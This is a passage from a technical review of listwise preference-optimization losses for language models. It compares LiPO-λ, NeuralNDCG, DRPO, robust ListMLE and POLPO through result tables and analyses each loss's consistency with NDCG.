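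LiPO-λ and DPO on all pairs differ only in the weights, so comparing them isolates the weights' effect. The weights added 1.2 points on summaries and 3.1 on dialogue. Holding either the gain difference or the discount difference constant worked less well than using both.

Human raters chose the LiPO-λ summary 40% of the time, the DPO summary 19% and the ListMLE summary 16%, and the remaining cases had no clear winner. For dialogue, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%. With an 11-billion-parameter policy and PaLM 2 as the judge, LiPO-λ led DPO by 1.4 points on summaries and 1.0 on dialogue.

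Liu and colleagues also trained on OpenAssistant, a dataset in which people ranked three responses per prompt. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons, DPO 25.5% and ListMLE 23.5%. The validation set has only 155 prompts, so LiPO-λ's lead over DPO amounts to two or three prompts.

### NeuralNDCG and ApproxNDCG on language models

Zhao and colleagues used NeuralNDCG, the smooth approximation based on a relaxed sort, as the loss in Ordinal Preference Optimization. They kept the log-ratio score and the list size of eight. The responses came from several models, including a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, and the reward model ArmoRM supplied the labels. Each list contained the two best and two worst responses to a prompt and four others chosen at random.

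They trained Qwen2-0.5B and Mistral-7B with eight losses. The first results column below is the win rate against the model before preference training, as judged by a separate preference model. The second is the average over four evaluations, two judged by reward or preference models and two by GPT-4.

| Loss | Qwen2-0.5B | Mistral-7B, average |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralNDCG | 64.3 | 80.9 |
| ApproxNDCG | 61.5 | 77.5 |
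| LiPO-λ | 62.3 | 80.7 |
| DPO, all pairs | 63.8 | 78.3 |
| Hinge loss, all pairs | 63.3 | 79.3 |
| ListMLE | 63.0 | 79.4 |
| DPO, best response against each other one | 60.3 | 79.2 |
| DPO, best against worst only | 60.8 | 67.4 |

NeuralNDCG and ApproxNDCG are the only losses in the table that are consistent with NDCG when labels are noisy. NeuralNDCG came first in both columns, while ApproxNDCG came sixth and seventh. If consistency explained NeuralNDCG's success, ApproxNDCG should have benefited too.

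Some of the differences are also small. The Qwen2 win rates come from 1,968 prompts, so their standard error is about 1.1 points, and NeuralNDCG leads DPO trained on all pairs by only 0.4 points. On Mistral-7B, it leads LiPO-λ by 0.14 points.

Learning the whole order wasn't essential. On Mistral-7B, training on comparisons between the best response and each of the other seven scored slightly higher on average than DPO on all 28 pairs, even though these comparisons provide no information about the order of the other seven. Using only the best and worst responses was much worse.

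Changing $\beta$ often had a larger effect than changing the loss. On Qwen2-0.5B, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 64.3% to 58.4% for NeuralNDCG and from 63.0% to 56.1% for ListMLE. Increasing the number of responses from two to eight raised NeuralNDCG's win rate from 61.9% to 64.3%, while the hinge loss reached 64.0% with only four responses at $\beta = 0.05$.

When Zhao and colleagues lowered NeuralNDCG's temperature to approximate NDCG more closely, the win rate tended to fall. They suggest that a step-like objective reduces the probability of good responses whose labels are nearly equal, and that its flat regions provide no gradient. With free scores, NeuralNDCG is consistent at every temperature, so differences in consistency can't explain the decline.

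Replacing the exponential gain with the label $\psi$ itself changed the win rate by less than a point. A small change is expected because ArmoRM's labels lie between 0 and 1, where $2^\psi - 1$ differs from $\psi$ by at most 0.09. In web search, with labels from 0 to 4, the same formula gives the top grade 15 times the gain of the lowest positive grade. LiPO's labels also lie between 0 and 1, so neither experiment tested a steep gain.

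Removing Sinkhorn scaling, which the consistency argument for NeuralNDCG relies on, lowered the win rate from 64.3% to 57.3%. The experiment doesn't show whether the loss of consistency or the distorted estimate of DCG caused the drop.

ApproxNDCG's high GPT-4 win rate on Mistral-7B may partly reflect a preference for longer answers. It produced the longest responses, with an average length of 1,284, compared with 828 before preference training. Its win rate was 85.8% on the AlpacaEval questions with GPT-4 as the judge. With ArmoRM as the judge, its win rate on the test prompts was only 74.6%, the lowest of any loss that used all eight responses.

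### Changing the score as well as the loss

*Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and Yu, 2024) introduced DRPO, which changes both the loss and the score. The loss approximates NDCG with a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons between neighbours. An ordinary sorting network swaps two neighbours if they are in the wrong order. DRPO instead takes a weighted mixture of swapping and not swapping, which makes the result differentiable.

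DRPO scores a response by its log-likelihood per token plus a term that depends on its position in the ranking. This term adds more to the scores of lower-ranked responses, so a better response needs a log-likelihood per token that is higher by a margin to outscore them. The margin also adapts to the average likelihood of earlier responses at the same position. Like SimPO, DRPO uses no reference policy in its score.

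The main experiments used Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, with eight responses per prompt and labels from a DeBERTa reward model. On Qwen1.5-0.5B, GPT-4 preferred DRPO's output to the dataset's preferred response in 42.8% of cases, compared with 35.6% for LiPO-λ, 35.7% for ListMLE and 26.8% for ListNet.

Zhou and colleagues also combined several losses with both scores, which makes it possible to separate the two changes. These are the win rates against the dataset's preferred response, as judged by the reward model:

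| Loss, Qwen1.5-0.5B | Log-ratio score | DRPO's score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, two responses | 39.5 | 43.6 |
| PiRank, a differentiable sort | 38.9 | 57.0 |
| Fast Soft Sort, another differentiable sort | 52.0 | 54.5 |
| Sorting network with cross-entropy | 44.5 | 47.7 |
| Sorting network with NDCG | 53.9 | 58.4 |

With the log-ratio score, the sorting-network NDCG loss reached 53.9%, about the same as LiPO-λ's 53.7%. By this measure, DRPO's advantage over LiPO-λ comes almost entirely from the score. Switching PiRank to DRPO's score raised its result by 18 points, to within 1.4 points of DRPO's. The loss still matters, since replacing cross-entropy with NDCG in the sorting network added about 10 points with either score.

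The choice of discount made no clear difference in experiments by Zhou and colleagues. They tried $1/\sqrt{k}$, $1/k$, $1/k^2$ and the usual logarithmic discount at rank $k$. GPT-4 win rates ranged from 40.4% to 43.4%, with reported variation of 4 to 5 points for each discount. With fixed labels, the best order is the same for any decreasing discount, so large differences would have had to come from the optimisation.

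NDCG and win rate also rose together over checkpoints of the same training run. This is weak evidence that raising NDCG improves win rate, because many quantities change together during training. On Mistral-7B, DRPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 26.5%, compared with 25.3% for LiPO-λ and 15.1% for DPO. On MT-Bench, LiPO-λ scored slightly higher than DRPO, at 7.4 compared with 7.3.

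### Listwise training in 2026

Recent work has moved from approximating NDCG towards handling unreliable rankings and training on the policy's own responses. Wu and colleagues modify ListMLE to protect it against errors in the observed ranking. Their loss is

$$(1-\rho)\,\varphi_{\mathrm{MLE}}(s, \tau) + \rho\,\max_{\tau'} \varphi_{\mathrm{MLE}}(s, \tau'),$$

where $\tau$ is the observed order and $\rho$ is a small constant. The worst order $\tau'$ is always the reverse of the model's current ranking, so finding it requires only a sort.

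One study trained Qwen3 models with log-ratio scores on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt. It corrupted training rankings either by swapping the two neighbouring responses with the closest ratings or by moving a lower-ranked response to the top. The table shows the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between Qwen3-8B's rankings and the uncorrupted rankings on held-out prompts. For the last two columns, every training ranking was corrupted.

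| Loss | Clean labels | Near-ties swapped | Wrong response on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.316 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| ListMLE | 0.362 | 0.322 | 0.103 |
| Robust ListMLE, $\rho = 0.05$ | 0.347 | 0.327 | 0.146 |

The robust version did slightly worse on clean labels and gained most when the top response was wrong. The gain disappeared at $\rho = 0.10$. ListMLE's advantage over DPO depended on the model. On clean labels, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 did slightly better with DPO (0.298 against 0.288).

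This experiment includes label noise, but it does not test consistency, which concerns the best ranking under the label distribution that produced the training data. Here the training labels are corrupt and the test labels are clean, so even a consistent loss could rank the test data poorly by fitting the corruption.

Wu and colleagues also let the current policy generate the responses and had a reward model rank them. They measured the share of prompts on which the reward model preferred the trained model to its starting point. For Qwen3-8B, lengthening the list from two responses to four lowered this share from 67.2% to 65.6% without the correction, but raised it from 69.5% to 71.9% with the correction ($\rho = 0.05$).

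Yamashita and colleagues' method, POLPO, trains on partial orders from verifiers, such as the tests for a program. One program ranks above another only if it passes every test that the other passes and at least one more. Two programs remain unordered if each passes a test that the other fails. They sampled eight programs per problem and compared POLPO with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that measures each response's reward against the rewards in its group. The table shows the percentage of problems in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, for which the final program passed every test.

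| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, reward is the share of tests passed | 42.5 | 66.6 |
| DPO on the same partial order | 39.7 | 66.3 |
| POLPO, ordered by share of tests passed | 42.0 | 67.4 |
| POLPO, partial order | 44.7 | 67.9 |

The last two rows use the same likelihood and differ only in which comparisons they include. If a program's label is the number of tests it passes, NDCG is higher when a program that passes tests 1 and 2 ranks above one that passes only test 3. The partial order omits that comparison, and the results were better without it. On the smaller model, the standard deviation over three training runs was 1.9 points for the pass-rate version and 0.6 for POLPO, so the gap of 2.7 points is suggestive but not conclusive. On the larger model, the gap was only 0.5 points.

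Comparing POLPO with DPO on the same partial order shows the effect of the loss. POLPO scored 5.0 points higher than DPO with the smaller model and 1.7 points higher with the larger. On IFM5, which tests following several instructions at once, it scored only 0.3 points higher (61.3% against 61.0%).

Qu and colleagues made a similarly controlled comparison for reinforcement learning. Their Listwise Policy Optimization explicitly fits the policy to its softmax target, while GRPO and two related methods take only an approximate step towards the same target. They matched the temperature within each pair of methods, so the two differed mainly in how they approached the target.

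Qu and colleagues ran 15 comparisons on arithmetic puzzles, mathematics, programming and geometry. They tested a reverse KL version, which minimises the divergence of the policy from the target, and a forward KL version, which has the form of ListNet's cross-entropy. Each had higher average accuracy than the baseline in 13 comparisons. When the model had several attempts at each problem, forward KL did better than the baseline in all 15 comparisons and reverse KL did better in 11. Qu and colleagues explain this by forward KL's tendency to keep some probability on every good response.

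### Which of these losses are consistent?

The classification below combines published results with derivations from the definitions. It applies to a single list of responses whose scores can take any value. "Fixed labels" means that the list always receives the same labels.

| Loss | Consistency with NDCG | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralNDCG, ApproxNDCG | consistent | the higher-scoring response gets the larger average discount |
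| DPO or hinge loss on all pairs, ListMLE | only under conditions such as fixed labels | uses only the order of the labels |
| Squared loss on labels, softmax over the label sum | only under conditions such as fixed labels | missing or wrong divisor |
| LiPO-λ | only under conditions such as fixed labels | doesn't divide by the ideal DCG |
| Robust ListMLE | only under conditions such as fixed labels and small $\rho$ | uses only the order, and can create ties |
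| Listwise Policy Optimization | only under conditions such as fixed rewards | the temperature isn't the ideal DCG |
| POLPO, DPO on selected pairs | inconsistent even with fixed labels | leaves some pairs unordered |
| DRPO | unknown | averages labels before applying the gain, and changes the score by rank |

LiPO-λ is inconsistent with respect to NDCG even with only two responses. In the earlier example, the labels are $(2, 0)$ with probability 0.6 and $(0, 3)$ with probability 0.4. The discount difference is the same in both cases, so LiPO-λ ranks the responses by expected gain and puts the second one first. This order maximises expected DCG but not expected NDCG.

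With three responses, LiPO-λ can fail for DCG too, because its weights depend on the current ranking. In the ambiguous query at $p = 0.45$, DCG is highest with item 1 last. The weights on the two pairs that involve item 1 sum to 0.63 when it is last and 0.5 when it is in the middle. Moving it to the middle lowers the expected loss from 0.434 to about 0.345 without improving the ranking. Gradient descent may still settle at the DCG-optimal order if it starts from scores with item 1 last, because the gradient doesn't account for the jump in the weights when two items change places.

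Robust ListMLE can fail with two responses even if only their order matters. Suppose a share $q$ of the rankings puts A above B. Setting the derivative to zero shows that A gets the higher score only if $(1-\rho)\,q > 1/2$. With $\rho = 0.05$, the scores that minimize the loss are tied whenever $q$ lies between 0.474 and 0.526, whereas ordinary ListMLE would separate them. The advantage of the robust loss is that it keeps the scores finite. If A always ranks above B, the optimal score difference is $\log 19 = 2.94$, while under ListMLE it is infinite.

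For Listwise Policy Optimization the direction of the divergence matters when rewards are noisy. Let $R_i$ be the reward of response $i$ and $T$ the temperature, and suppose the update starts from the policy that produced the samples. Minimising the expected reverse KL divergence gives

$$P_i \propto \exp\!\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R_i}{T}\right]\right).$$

With binary rewards and $T$ equal to the ideal DCG, this is the NDCG-optimal order. The experiments instead set the temperature to 1, the standard deviation of the rewards or their mean. In the ambiguous query, these rank item 1 first when $p$ exceeds 0.5, 0.5 and 0.333 respectively, while the NDCG-optimal threshold is 0.380. The forward KL version averages the softmax targets, so it has the same problem as ListNet. Neither problem matters when a verifier always gives the same response the same reward.

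### A test of consistency itself

None of these language-model experiments compares a consistent listwise loss with an inconsistent one under conditions where consistency affects the best ranking. Zhao and colleagues come closest by training NeuralNDCG, ApproxNDCG and ListMLE on the same data with the same score. But ArmoRM gives each response one fixed label, so the same order is best under all three losses.

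A direct test would need several independent sets of grades for each list, with some held back to measure NDCG. It could compare two versions of softmax cross-entropy, one weighted by the normalised gains and the other by the same gains rescaled to sum to one. To give each prompt the same total weight in both versions, the second could multiply every list's loss by that prompt's average total weight. This factor doesn't change the best order for a prompt, so the versions would differ only in how they weight conflicting grades.

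The effect might be hard to detect. The two versions differ only slightly in expected NDCG in the ambiguous query example, and including prompts on which they agree would make the average difference even smaller. The experiment would therefore need many prompts with conflicting grades. $\beta$ would also have to be tuned separately for each loss, because the two losses produce different score gaps.
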